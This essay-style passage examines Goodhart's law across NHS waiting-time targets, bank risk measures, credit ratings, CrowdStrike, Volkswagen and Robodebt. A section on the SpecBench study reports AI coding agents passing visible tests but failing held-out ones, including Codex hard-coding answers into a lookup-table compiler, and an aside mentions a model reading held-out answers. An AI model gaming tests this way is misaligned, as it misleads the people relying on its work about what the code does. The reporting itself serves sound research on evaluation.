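In 2001 the British government introduced star ratings for health service organisations in England. Each rating combined about 50 measures, but a few key targets, mostly on waiting times, counted most. The government published the ratings, and managers with poor results risked losing their jobs. In *What's measured is what matters*, Bevan and Hood (2006) called the system "targets and terror" and compared it with Soviet planning.

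Reported waiting times fell sharply. In 2002, 23 percent of patients spent more than four hours in accident and emergency departments. By the spring of 2004, only 5.3 percent did, even though more people were using the departments. Since 1996, ambulance services had been expected to reach 75 percent of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, but in 1999–2000 some managed only 40 percent. Once the target counted towards the ratings, even the worst service managed nearly 70 percent.

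Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland had similar health services but did not publish star ratings or punish managers in this way. In March 2003, according to official figures, almost no patients in England had been waiting more than a year for planned hospital treatment, compared with 10 percent in Scotland, 16 percent in Wales and 22 percent in Northern Ireland. This comparison is stronger evidence than the English figures alone, but other differences between the countries could also help explain the gap.

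Gaming was also widespread. Inspectors found that a third of ambulance services had "corrected" their response times, and in some records a suspicious number of calls fell just inside eight minutes. Some hospitals kept patients in ambulances outside until staff were sure of seeing them within four hours, which could delay those ambulances from reaching the next emergency. To meet a target for admitting patients to a bed, some put trolleys in hallways and counted them as beds. Auditors found that nine hospital organisations had improperly altered their waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patients' records.

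The worst documented harm occurred at a hospital that met its target for seeing new eye patients on time by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. Over two years, at least 25 patients lost their sight as a result. The waiting-time figures did not show this because they covered only first appointments.

Patient surveys give some idea of how much of the improvement was real. In 2002–03, 69 percent of emergency patients said they had spent less than four hours in the department. Two years later, 77 percent said so, while the official figure was 96 percent. Patients may misremember how long they waited, but their answers suggest a real improvement that was smaller than the hospitals reported. Bevan and Hood are more cautious because nobody systematically audited the data. The journalist Nicholas Timmins, quoted in an LSE leaflet promoting Bevan's research, had no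 doubt that the targets worked and that waiting times fell sharply.

The targets probably shortened waits, but some patients received worse care as a result. Whether the shorter waits justified this depends on how much harm was done, which the system was not designed to measure.

### Several metrics, held-out measures and limited optimisation

One obvious remedy is to use several metrics. If four proxies have independent normal errors, each with the same variance as the true value, averaging them cuts the error variance to a quarter. The expected true value for an average score of 4 is then 3.2, compared with 2 for a single proxy with the same score. But if the errors have a correlation of 0.5, it is only about 2.5. Averaging also protects poorly against heavy-tailed errors, because a single error of 100 among four scores raises their average by 25. The median is less sensitive to such errors.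 Majka and El-Mhamdi leave open how best to combine metrics.

Adding more metrics helps less when people change their behaviour in response to them. The star ratings used about 50 metrics and still left out follow-up appointments for eye patients. Bevan and Hood cite research that found no relationship between a hospital's stars and the quality of its adult intensive care. They also draw on a model by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom (1991), in which leaving important parts of the work unmeasured causes distortion, even with a few good measures or many poor ones.

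Another approach is to check results against a held-out measure, one that nobody has optimised. Questions kept out of training exposed the decline of the legal model, and patient surveys served a similar purpose in England. A held-out measure becomes less reliable with repeated use. Suppose a developer trains 100 versions of a model, each of which answers half of all possible questions correctly, and tests them on the same 320 held-out questions. The best version will score about 57 percent by luck alone. A held-out test is also useless if the system can access the answers, as GPT-5.6 Sol did.

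The third option is to optimise less. Gao and colleagues found that penalising KL divergence during training had about the same effect on the gold score as stopping early. Either can work, but the developer has to know roughly where the gold score peaks, and can't tell this from the proxy score. In the legal model, accuracy on a small held-out set had already fallen from 50 to 33 percent by step 45 of 476.

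A limit on KL divergence can also fail completely if the errors are heavy-tailed, because a model can exploit a rare and enormous error while staying close to its starting point. Suppose one answer in a million has a proxy score of 1,000 because of an error, and training raises its frequency to one in a hundred. The average score rises by 10, but the KL divergence is only about 0.08, less than the 0.19 from picking the better of two answers. If scores were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the same divergence could raise the average by at most 0.4.

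Developers can instead update the proxy during training by collecting new judgements of the model's latest answers. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), each update made the proxy agree again with the expert model it imitated. But a proxy that had learned only from numerical scores was over-optimised again within 200 training steps every time, while one that had also learned from written feedback resisted over-optimisation better. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes research in which the benefit of retraining shrank with each round.

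Updating a measure costs money, and stopping optimisation early means accepting a lower score. A hospital manager who refused to cancel follow-up appointments would have reported longer waits than one who cancelled them, and the more careful manager could have lost their job under the star ratings.

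## Financial risk measures that concealed risk

Value at risk (VaR), the risk measure that banks have used most since the 1990s, is the loss that a position should exceed only on a stated small share of days. If a bank's 99 percent one-day VaR is $50 million, it expects to lose more than that on about one day in a hundred. Like England's waiting-time figures, VaR leaves out some of the worst harm, because it doesn't measure how far losses exceed $50 million on those days.

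J.P. Morgan popularised value at risk (VaR) by publishing its method in 1994. Two years later the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank regulation, let banks use their own VaR models to work out how much capital they needed against trading losses. (Capital is the owners' money, which absorbs losses before lenders lose anything.) Many banks also gave each trading desk a VaR limit.

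Suppose a position gains 1 on 99.2 percent of days and loses 200 on the other 0.8 percent. The large loss happens on fewer than one day in a hundred, so the 99 percent VaR shows no loss at all. Yet the average daily result is

0.992 × 1 − 0.008 × 200 = −0.61

and the chance of at least one large loss in 250 trading days is 1 − 0.992²⁵⁰, or 87 percent. A trader held to a VaR limit is free to take this position at any size. There is an even chance that it will make money every day for the first four months, and a 13 percent chance that it will do so all year, in which case the trader will probably get a bonus.

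Anyone who sells insurance against a rare event holds roughly this kind of position. Suleyman Basak and Alexander Shapiro (2001) showed that an investor who optimises under a VaR limit often takes more risk than one without a limit, and loses more when things go wrong. The limit encourages the investor to avoid moderate losses and accept very large ones, much as the forester in Carlson and Doyle's model left large blocks of trees where sparks were rare.

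VaR can also make a safer choice look worse. If the trader puts half the money into each of two independent positions of this kind, the chance of losing the full 200 in one day falls from 0.8 percent to less than 0.01 percent. But the chance that at least one position fails is 1.6 percent, so the VaR rises from zero to 99.5. Philippe Artzner and colleagues (1999) argued for this reason that VaR is not an acceptable measure of risk.

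The Swiss bank UBS is a real example. It owned large amounts of "super-senior" mortgage securities, which would lose money only after other investors had absorbed heavy losses. UBS told its shareholders in April 2008 that it had insured some of these holdings against only the first 2 to 4 percent of losses and then treated them as fully hedged. The insured holdings therefore counted as zero against its VaR limits. UBS lost about $18.7 billion on American mortgages in 2007, much of it on super-senior holdings.

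### From a correlation to a credit rating

A mortgage-backed security passes the payments from a pool of home loans to investors. The bank that creates it, the issuer, divides it into slices called tranches. The bottom slice takes the first losses, and the top one loses money only if a large share of borrowers default. Rating agencies, chiefly Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch, grade the slices for safety, from triple-A down. Before the crisis, 80 to 95 percent of a typical pool of subprime mortgages (loans to borrowers with poor credit records) went into triple-A slices.

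Whether so much of a pool deserves that grade depends on how likely the borrowers are to default together. In 2000 David Li, who worked at the RiskMetrics Group, a company that J.P. Morgan had spun off two years earlier, proposed calculating this with a Gaussian copula, a formula that combines separate default probabilities into a joint one. In its simplest version, borrower i defaults if

√ρ × M + √(1 − ρ) × Z_i < Φ⁻¹(p)

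Here M is the state of the economy and Z_i is the borrower's own luck, both drawn from a standard normal distribution. Φ⁻¹(p) is the threshold that makes each borrower's chance of default equal to p. The correlation ρ is 0 if borrowers default independently and 1 if they all default or none do. In a very large pool individual luck averages out, so the chance that more than a share x of the borrowers default is

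Φ( (Φ⁻¹(p) − √(1 − ρ) × Φ⁻¹(x)) / √ρ )

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. Suppose the top slice starts to lose money once 20 percent of borrowers default. The table gives the chance of that.

| Each borrower's chance of default | ρ = 0.05 | ρ = 0.10 | ρ = 0.20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 0.01% | 0.4% | 2.3% |
| 10% | 2.0% | 6.3% | 12% |

If ρ is 0.20 but an analyst estimates it at 0.05, the slice is about 200 times as likely to lose money as the analyst thinks. If each borrower is also twice as likely to default as estimated, a loss is about 1,000 times as likely. Analysts had to estimate ρ and the default probability from records of years when house prices were mostly rising and borrowers in trouble could sell or refinance. American house prices then fell by about 27 percent between 2006 and 2012 on the Case-Shiller national index. This is the extremal variant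 of Goodhart's law, in which a relationship breaks down outside the usual conditions.

Investors were less keen on the slices below triple-A. According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which the US Congress set up to investigate the crisis, the collateralised debt obligation (CDO) created new demand for them. An issuer pooled lower-rated slices from many mortgage securities and divided the pool into new slices, most of which received a triple-A rating.

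This second round of pooling depends much more on the correlation. With p at 5 percent and ρ at 0.10, a slice that fails once 10 percent of its borrowers default has a 9 percent chance of failing, according to the formula. The first round of pooling has already averaged out the borrowers' individual luck, and what remains is mostly the state of the economy, which all the slices share. In the model, 100 such slices all fail in the same conditions, so the chance that more than 30 fail is also 9 percent. If the slices were independent, that chance would be less than one in a million.

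The copula played a smaller part in the financial crisis than the journalist Felix Salmon suggested in 2009, when he called it "the formula that killed Wall Street". S&P and Fitch used versions of it for CDOs, but Moody's long relied on a simpler method, and the agencies rated the underlying mortgage securities with other models. Donald MacKenzie and Taylor Spears (2014) interviewed the specialists who built and used such models and found that many were well aware of the copula's weaknesses. But every method required someone to judge how strongly defaults would cluster, and the agencies' estimates were much too low.

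### Structuring deals to get the rating

Issuers could often run a rating agency's model before submitting a deal, and change the deal until it passed. Michael Lewis describes one technique in *The Big Short* (2010). The agencies looked at a pool's average credit score, so an issuer could reach the required average by mixing borrowers who had very low scores with borrowers who had high ones. Suppose borrowers default 30 percent of the time at a score of 550, 10 percent at 615 and 5 percent at 680. A pool split evenly between 550s and 680s has the same average score as a pool of 615s, but a default rate of 17.5 percent instead of 10.

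Issuers paid for the ratings and could choose which agency to hire. Benmelech and Dlugosz (2009) found in *Credit Rating Crisis* that slices rated by only one agency were more likely to be downgraded later, which is consistent with issuers shopping around for the highest rating. They also found that mortgages from 2005 and 2006 made up about 75 percent of the CDOs built from asset-backed securities, so these CDOs were much less diversified than their many parts suggested.

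Credit rating agencies did not always follow their own models. John Griffin and Dragon Tang (2012) examined 916 CDOs and found that one leading agency often made the triple-A portion larger than its main model supported. The CDOs with the biggest adjustments later had the worst downgrades. In these cases, a better formula would have helped only if the agency had accepted its results.

Capital rules gave banks a reason to buy highly rated mortgage securities. Under American rules from 2001, a bank typically needed $4 of capital to hold $100 of ordinary home loans, but only $1.60 to hold $100 of triple-A or double-A securities made from such loans. By holding the securities instead of the loans, a bank could reduce its required capital by 60 percent, even though the borrowers were no more likely to repay. Everyone involved in the deal gained from a high rating as long as house prices didn't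 fall.

### The downgrades

According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, Moody's gave a triple-A rating to 30 mortgage-related securities every working day in 2006. It eventually downgraded 83 percent of the mortgage securities it had rated triple-A that year, and 73 percent fell to "junk", meaning below investment grade.

The New York Times (2008) followed a $338 million pool of second mortgages that Goldman Sachs put together. Moody's and S&P rated its safest slice triple-A in August 2006. Moody's cut it to the lowest investment grade a year later and to junk in December 2007. Ratings could also stay high while similar securities were failing. National Mortgage News reported that when Moody's downgraded $33.4 billion of 2006 subprime securities in October 2007, it reaffirmed the triple-A ratings on another $258.6 billion of securities.

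A downgraded security does not necessarily lose money, however. NBER's *Evaluating the Role of Credit Ratings in the 2008 Crisis* summarises research by Juan Ospina and Harald Uhlig on mortgage securities without a government-backed guarantee. By the end of 2013, losses on these securities totalled less than $350 billion, about 6.5 percent of their pre-crisis market value, and the triple-A subprime slices did comparatively well. Ospina and Uhlig regard this as evidence against the view that bad ratings were a major cause of the crisis.

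Their figures do not cover CDOs, which did far worse. Larry Cordell, Yilin Huang and Meredith Williams (2011) estimated that CDOs made from such securities would lose $420 billion, or 65 percent of the amount issued. The copula example would lead one to expect this difference, because an error in the correlation that moderately damages a pool of loans can destroy a pool of slices.

### The London Whale

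In 2012 JPMorgan Chase, the successor to the bank that popularised VaR, lost about $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts. The losses came from the Chief Investment Office (CIO), which invested the bank's spare deposits. One of its London traders held such large positions that rivals called him the London Whale. The fullest accounts are two 2013 reports, one by the staff of a Senate subcommittee and one by the bank's task force.

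The episode began with an attempt to make the portfolio look less risky. The bank wanted to reduce its risk-weighted assets, the figure that determines how much capital it needs. Selling the positions would have been expensive, so the traders added new ones meant to offset them, and the portfolio tripled to $157 billion in three months. A trader quoted in Risk.net's *JP Morgan manipulated VAR and CRM models at London whale unit* said that the book kept growing and that there was "no hope".

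In January 2012 the growing portfolio pushed the office over its VaR limit. The bank temporarily raised the limit, then adopted a new VaR model for the office at the end of the month. The office's reported VaR fell overnight from $132 million to $66 million. Its analysts had decided that the old model overstated the risk, according to a Senate report passage quoted in Naked Capitalism's *Senate “Whale” Report Reveals JP Morgan as a Lying, Scheming Rogue Trader* (2013). The blog describes the change as part of a cover-up. The bank's task force put more blame on careless review but acknowledged that pressure to end the breach may have hurried the approval.

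The new model ran on spreadsheets, and staff copied figures from one to another by hand. CFO, a magazine for finance executives, reports that the bank never automated the calculations and that an internal review called them "error prone". One spreadsheet was supposed to divide the change in a rate by the average of the old and new rates, but it divided by their sum. If a rate rose from 2 to 3 percent, the result was 0.2 instead of 0.4. The task force thought this had probably halved the estimated volatility and lowered the VaR. The error may not explain the whole fall in VaR, since staff had expected the new method to give lower figures.

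Other measures gave better warnings. One model put the possible loss over a year at $6.3 billion, but a senior risk manager dismissed its output as "garbage", according to Insider Monkey's *JPMorgan Chase & Co. (JPM)*, a summary of the Senate report. The eventual loss was close to that figure partly by luck, because the model estimated an extreme outcome, not a likely one. By February the portfolio had reached about 270 percent of another set of limits. The head of the office agreed to raise them, saying she had "no memory" of them and that they were outdated.

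On 10 May the bank disclosed a loss of about $2 billion, according to a later SEC order against it. The bank also went back to the old VaR model, which raised the office's average VaR for the first quarter from the $67 million reported in April to $129 million. The Congressional Research Service's *JP Morgan Trading Losses* notes concern that the change of model had left investors without adequate information about the risk. In its *CIO Task Force Update* (2012) that July, JPMorgan Chase called the office's judgement, execution and handling of warnings "poor".

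A correct VaR would have been better but still a poor guide to the eventual loss, which was 47 times the old model's $132 million. A one-day VaR is most useful to a trader who can sell within about a day. The CIO's positions were so large that selling them quickly would have moved the price against it, and its rivals knew this.

The loss did not endanger JPMorgan Chase, which still made a profit of $21.3 billion that year.

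### When shared limits force everyone to sell

The economists Jon Danielsson and Hyun Song Shin (2003) described a more basic problem, which would remain even if every bank calculated its VaR correctly. Traders' precautions can change prices, but risk models usually treat prices like the weather, which stays the same however many people carry umbrellas. Danielsson and Shin called the risk created by these precautions endogenous, meaning it comes from inside the system.

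They compared it to London's Millennium Bridge, which opened in June 2000 and closed two days later because it swayed. So many pedestrians were extremely unlikely to fall into step by chance. But when the bridge moved slightly, people all adjusted their steps in the same way to keep their balance, which pushed it further.

A shared VaR limit can have the same effect. Suppose a bank has assets worth 100 and capital of 10, and its VaR may not exceed its capital. Its VaR is 10 percent of its assets, so it is at the limit. If prices fall by 2 percent, its assets are worth 98 and its capital falls to 8, which supports only 80 of assets, so it has to sell 18. If the fall also raises the measured VaR to 12 percent of assets, the bank can hold only 67 and has to sell 31. One bank could do this without much effect on the market, but if many banks with similar assets sell together, prices fall again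 and force more sales, as with the automated traders of 1987.

In calm markets the process reverses. If the measured VaR drops to 8 percent, the original capital of 10 supports assets of 125, so banks borrow more and push prices up. Measured risk can therefore be lowest when banks have borrowed the most.

Danielsson, Shin and five colleagues, including Charles Goodhart, warned regulators in 2001 that VaR rules could cause crashes that would not otherwise happen. Later evidence partly supports this warning. Tobias Adrian and Shin (2014) found that large investment banks borrowed less relative to their capital when their measured risk rose, which kept VaR at a fairly steady share of capital. But lenders were also demanding more collateral during the crisis, which would have forced banks to sell even without VaR limits.

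Credit ratings created another shared threshold, because many funds could hold only top-rated securities. The earlier ratings had been wrong, but lowering so many of them at once also did damage. HousingWire reports that a 2011 Senate study blamed mass downgrades for triggering the collapse of the markets for mortgage securities and CDOs.

### The case for blaming leverage and incentives

The majority of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, six of its ten members, concluded that the crisis was the result of human action and inaction, "not of Mother Nature or ...". Lenders made loans that they knew borrowers could not afford. Firms that sampled loans before repackaging them found that many failed to meet the required standards, and sold the securities anyway. They would have learned nothing new about those loans from a better risk model.

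The commission also stressed leverage, the use of borrowed money to buy assets. By one measure, the five largest investment banks had up to $40 of assets for every $1 of capital in 2007, so a fall of less than 3 percent in the value of their assets could wipe them out. At the end of that year Bear Stearns had $11.8 billion of capital and was borrowing up to $70 billion overnight, so its lenders could refuse to renew the loans on any morning. A loss of 6.5 percent, the figure that Ospina and Uhlig found for mortgage securities, would have hurt a bank with plenty of capital but made one with $40 of assets for every $1 of capital insolvent.

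VaR's defenders can also point to Goldman Sachs. In December 2006, after the bank's mortgage business had lost money for several days in a row, its managers reviewed their positions, VaR figures and other risk measures, and decided to reduce their exposure. They treated VaR as one piece of evidence and did not assume that being within the limit made a position safe.

This defence is right that the numbers did not force anyone to be reckless, but the measures and the incentives worked together and are not rival explanations. Triple-A ratings lowered the capital that banks needed, which allowed the leverage, and VaR limits let traders earn bonuses on positions with rare, ruinous losses. The measures also affected what managers looked at. Citigroup's chief executive told the commission that $40 billion of highly rated mortgage securities would "not in any way have excited my attention". The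 commission complained that models had too often replaced judgement. Goldman could cut its exposure because other firms were still buying, so a whole market could not easily do the same.

### What expected shortfall repairs

In 2016 the Basel Committee decided to replace VaR with expected shortfall for most calculations of capital against trading losses. Expected shortfall is the average loss over a stated share of the worst days, which the committee set at 2.5 percent. In the example at the start of this section, those days include every loss of 200, along with some ordinary days:

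(0.8 × 200 − 1.7 × 1) / 2.5 = 63

A position whose VaR showed no loss therefore has an expected shortfall of 63, and a limit on expected shortfall would restrict its size. Splitting the money between two independent positions no longer makes the investment look riskier. If gains and losses follow a normal distribution, the new measure gives almost the same figure as the old 99 percent VaR, so the change matters most for heavy-tailed risks.

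The committee addressed two other weaknesses. Banks must base the calculation on a past period of stress, which makes the figure less likely to shrink in calm years, and assume that some assets take as long as 120 days to sell. Regulators have been slow to apply these rules. The committee moved the original deadline from 2019 to 2023, and regulators in several large economies missed the new one too.

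Expected shortfall is still an average. A position that loses 20,000 on 0.008 percent of days also has an expected shortfall of 63, but that loss could bankrupt a firm that can easily bear a loss of 200. The chance of a year passing without such a loss is 98 percent. Expected shortfall is also harder to estimate than VaR, since the worst 2.5 percent of a year's trading is about six days. If none of them contains a large loss, a bank that relies on that year's record will find no risk, as it would with VaR. Because expected shortfall is harder to check against results, the committee still tests banks' models by counting how often losses exceed VaR.

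Switching to expected shortfall does little about the other failures. A spreadsheet error that halves the volatility estimate will roughly halve the expected shortfall estimate too, and an issuer can still structure a security to suit whatever model a rating agency uses. Banks subject to the same expected shortfall limit will also have to sell at the same time if losses reduce their capital.

Regulators therefore added a much cruder rule, the leverage ratio, which requires capital of at least 3 percent of a bank's total exposure, regardless of how risky the bank estimates its assets to be. A bank cannot change this ratio by switching to a more favourable VaR model. But because the rule counts a government bond and a subprime loan equally, a bank that is short of capital has a reason to choose the riskier loan.

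## Automated checks that pass what they should stop

A bank's VaR limit works as a gate, because a position within the limit goes ahead, often without further review. Many organisations leave such decisions to automated checks, which are tests by which software allows or blocks a change, product, claim or action without human judgement. For example, a bank's computer approves or declines a card payment within a second or so.

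A check can pass something harmful for three reasons. The check may be faulty. It may work properly but test conditions unlike those of use. Microsoft's load tests, for example, ran on older machines than the ones that later stalled. Or somebody may have built the product to pass the check without making it safe. Repeating the check doesn't help in any of these cases, because the same product will pass again.

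People often introduce a check so that they can work faster, and they drop other precautions once something has passed. The faults the check misses can then do more harm than they would have if everyone had stayed as careful as before. Suppose a company makes 1,000 changes a year to software on its customers' computers, and 10 of them are faulty. It can first try each change on 1 percent of the computers, where it notices every fault, or it can send each change to everyone once it passes a check that catches 95 percent of faults.

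| Precaution | Incidents per year | Computers affected each time | Average total per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trial on 1% of computers | 10 | 1% | 10% |
| Check, then release to all | 0.5 | 100% | 50% |
| Check, then trial on 1% | 0.5 | 1% | 0.5% |

Replacing the trial with the check makes incidents 20 times rarer but, on average, makes total damage five times as great. The check would have to catch 99 percent of faults to match the trial. Using both works far better than using either alone.

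### CrowdStrike, 19 July 2024

CrowdStrike's Falcon software watches for attacks on customers' computers. On Windows, part of Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where a fault can crash the whole machine. CrowdStrike released new versions of Falcon in stages, starting with its own staff, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. It also sent out small data files describing new attack techniques. It did not release these files in stages, and a program called the Content Validator checked them before release.

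CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the failure to a template the company added in February 2024 to detect one family of attacks. The template's definition listed 21 fields, but the code supplied only 20 values. The mismatch did no harm as long as the 21st field contained a wildcard, which matches anything, because the program then did not need to look up the missing value. All 12 automated test cases had a wildcard there, and so did the files CrowdStrike sent to customers in March and April.

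On 19 July a new file required a specific value in the 21st field. The validator checked the file against the template's definition, which specified 21 fields, but not against the code, and passed it. On customers' computers the program tried to read a 21st value, went past the end of the list and crashed Windows. The valve light at Three Mile Island was misleading in a similar way.

The validator was faulty, and the earlier tests had used values unlike the later ones. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) lists the company's reasons for releasing the file: a stress test in March, the success of earlier files, and "trust in the checks performed in the Content Validator". None of these involved running the new file. Loading it on a single test computer would very probably have revealed the fault.

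CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later. By then many computers were crashing each time they restarted, and staff had to repair many of them by hand. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* reports Microsoft's estimate that the update affected about 8.5 million Windows devices. These were less than 1 percent of all Windows devices, but they included computers at hospitals and airlines.

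### The Facebook outage of 4 October 2021

A faulty check also contributed to Facebook's outage of October 2021. According to Facebook (2021), staff doing routine maintenance issued a command to assess the capacity of the backbone, the network that links its data centres. The command instead disconnected all the data centres. Facebook had an audit tool for stopping such mistakes, but a bug kept it from stopping this one.

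Another automatic check then worked as designed and made the outage worse. Facebook's DNS servers, which tell browsers where to find its sites, withdraw their own addresses from the internet if they can't reach the data centres. This makes sense when one location has a bad connection, because users can go to another. But this time the servers at every location lost contact at once, so they all withdrew their addresses. The DNS servers were still running, but nobody could find Facebook, Instagram or WhatsApp for about six hours.

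The loss of DNS also broke many of the tools that engineers normally used to investigate outages. They had to go to the data centres, which Facebook had deliberately made hard to enter, and work on routers that were hard to modify even on site. Facebook had rehearsed losing a whole region but never the entire backbone. The rehearsals still helped, because they had taught engineers how to bring traffic back gradually without causing new crashes.

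Facebook told Communications of the ACM that it had nothing to add to its blog post, so outsiders don't know what the command or the bug was and can't judge how easily Facebook could have found the bug. A common way to find such bugs is to give a check something it should reject, because approving harmless commands, however many, doesn't show that it can stop a dangerous one.

### Volkswagen's test mode

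American regulators tested cars' emissions on rollers in a laboratory, following a published schedule of speeds. From 2008 Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software designed to recognise this test by monitoring the steering wheel, speed, air pressure and how long the engine had been running. The cars ran their pollution controls fully when these readings matched the test, and weakened them otherwise. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) said that on the road the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, gases that damage the lungs.

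The full controls put more strain on the exhaust system. Volkswagen admitted in its 2017 plea agreement that when parts began to fail, its engineers suspected some cars were staying in test mode on the road. They then made the software better at recognising a test. About 11 million cars worldwide had such software. Steven Barrett and colleagues (2015) estimated that the excess emissions from driving up to 2015 would cause about 59 early deaths in the United States alone.

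A research group, the International Council on Clean Transportation, exposed the gap between laboratory and road emissions largely by accident. It expected American diesels to be clean and hoped to show them to Europe as an example. In 2013 it had engineers from West Virginia University put portable measuring equipment in three cars. Two were Volkswagens, and both met the standard in a California laboratory. On the road, one emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and the other 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit, so the standard could be met in ordinary driving.

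Volkswagen at first blamed technical problems and recalled cars to update their software. California's regulators tested the updated cars and still found high emissions. Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015, after regulators refused to approve its 2016 models.

A car can pass a laboratory emissions test and still exceed the limit on the road, even without software that recognises the test. The same research group reported in 2014 that modern diesel cars it had tested on the road, mostly in Europe, emitted about seven times the European limit on average. The European laboratory test used slow acceleration and mild temperatures, and a carmaker could tune its engines for those conditions. A carmaker that did this was exploiting a known difference between the test and real driving, so the problem was partly an unrealistic test and partly a product built to pass it.

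### Code that AI agents write to pass tests

Programmers usually check code with a test suite, a set of small programs that run it and compare the results with the right answers. AI agents can now write more code than anyone has time to read, so the tests may be the only check left. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured how far such tests overstate the code's quality.

They gave agents 30 tasks, from a program of about 1,500 lines that reads data files to an operating system kernel of about 110,000 lines. Each agent received a written specification and a set of visible tests, which it could run as often as it liked. The visible tests mostly tried one feature at a time. A second set of tests, which the agents never saw, combined the features in ways that the specification required. A program that met the specification should pass both sets, so the researchers measured

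gap = share of visible tests passed − share of held-out tests passed

Almost all the agents scored nearly perfectly on the visible tests, but their held-out scores varied widely. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had average gaps of 43 to 48 percentage points between the two scores. Gaps also grew with task size, and the 90th-percentile gap rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in code. However, size explained only about a fifth of the variation, and some large tasks were easy to split into separate parts.

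The most blatant case involved a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a computer. Codex, OpenAI's agent, ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the answers in a 2,900-line table. The compiler it produced only looked up answers in that table, so it passed 97 percent of the visible tests and none of the held-out tests. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler that passed 53 percent of the visible tests and 43 percent of the held-out tests. The search program running Codex selected the lookup table based only on the visible score.

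Such deliberate exploits were rare. More often, an agent wrote separate pieces of code that didn't work together. One agent's database could join tables, group rows and filter groups separately, and it passed every visible test. But it failed when a query needed all three, and it passed only 35 percent of the held-out tests.

Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap "reward hacking", which overstates how much of it is gaming. The gap is better evidence that the visible tests are a poor guide than that agents cheat. An agent that can build each feature but can't combine them may simply lack the skill, and the weaker models had larger gaps. In the compiler task, 61 of the 299 held-out tests check whether the compiler rejects invalid programs. The visible tests cover only ordinary language features, so a compiler that never rejected anything could lose 20 points without any gaming.

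The researchers found the same weakness in a 186,000-line compiler that Claude had written under human supervision. The compiler had passed its developers' checks against a well-known suite of more than 900 programs. On SpecBench, it passed 97.8 percent of the visible tests and 83.3 percent of the held-out ones. The held-out score was lower mainly because the compiler accepted invalid programs. The well-known suite checks that valid programs run correctly, and nobody had tested the compiler on invalid ones.

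Showing the agents more difficult tests had mixed results. On one database task, visible tests that combined features reduced the gap from 35 points to 9. On the compiler task, richer tests increased the gap by 25 points. In an earlier study of code optimisation, models reviewed their own work for signs of gaming. This reduced gaming in some settings and increased it in others, so self-review isn't a dependable substitute for tests that the agent can't see.

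### Robodebt

Governments also use automated checks on people. From 2015 to 2019, Australia ran a scheme, later known as Robodebt, to recover welfare payments from people who seemed to have under-reported their earnings. The scheme removed most of the steps that had previously stopped the government's own false claims.

A person's benefit depended on what they earned in each fortnight. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes how the scheme took annual income from tax records, spread it evenly across fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported. Suppose a student earns A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the second half. If the records don't show when she worked, the system assigns her an income of A$1,000 in all 26 fortnights. She appears to have hidden A$1,000 in each of the 13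 fortnights when she truthfully reported earning nothing.

A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with strong legal powers, reported on the scheme in 2023. The law blog post *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reproduces much of its overview. Before Robodebt, a mismatch with the tax records was only a reason to investigate. Each year, officers reviewed the 20,000 or so files with the largest discrepancies. They contacted the person and, if that didn't resolve the discrepancy, required the employer to give more detail.

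Robodebt reversed the burden of proof by treating averaged income as evidence of a debt unless the person disproved it, sometimes for work done five years earlier. The department had told people on its website to keep payslips for only six months. It deliberately left the compliance division's phone number off its letters so that people would respond online. If someone didn't reply, the system could automatically raise a debt and add a 10 percent penalty.

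In effect, the system treated a failure to respond as an admission of debt. Pilots in 2015 had shown that only about 40 percent of people made contact. Some never received the letter because they had moved since they last claimed benefits. Others logged in and confirmed their annual income without knowing that the system would average it. From September 2016 the department sent 20,000 letters a week, equal to the number of files its officers had once reviewed in a year. By late January 2017 it had raised debts based on averaging against 99,404 people, 76 percent of those who had been through the online process.

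SBS, an Australian broadcaster, reports that the scheme raised A$1.76 billion from around 526,000 people, and that despair over the debts led some people to take their own lives. *Accountability and justice*, an earlier report, gives lower figures of A$1.73 billion and about 433,000 people. The government eventually cancelled the debts and refunded what people had paid. In September 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation, which RNZ (2025) says brought total repayments and compensation to A$2.4 billion. The government had expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years from the package that included the scheme.

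The Royal Commission called the removal of "the human element" a key factor in the harm, according to IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*. This seems to explain the scale of the harm, since officers could not have pursued so many people without automation. But using averaging to prove a debt would have been unlawful even if a person had done it. Government lawyers had raised this concern in late 2014, and the proposal that went to Cabinet did not mention averaging or the legal risk.

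Human oversight of Robodebt also failed. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, investigated the scheme in early 2017 and concluded that it was lawful, and it continued for more than two years. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later found that one senior official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman and that another had misled colleagues while they were preparing the Cabinet proposal. It cleared four other people of corrupt conduct. Robodebt is not a good example of brittle failure, because newspapers were reporting many complaints within months of its expansion, and officials continued the scheme despite ample warning.

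### Automated checks and human reviewers

These failures don't show that people would have done better. In a study Eric Poon and colleagues published in 2010, observers watched nurses at a Boston hospital give more than 14,000 doses of medicine. Without an automated check, 11.5 percent of doses involved an error other than bad timing. When nurses scanned bar codes on the patient's wristband and the medicine, 6.8 percent did. That is a reduction of about two-fifths, which few changes to human procedure achieve.

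People also made some of the mistakes behind the failed checks. A person at CrowdStrike chose the wildcards for the test files, and a colleague reading the new file would probably not have noticed that the code supplied one value too few. Knight Capital would have benefited from more automated checks, since one on its router's orders could have stopped the trading within seconds. Nobody reports the faulty updates that a validator blocks, so anyone who judges automated checks by famous failures will underrate them.

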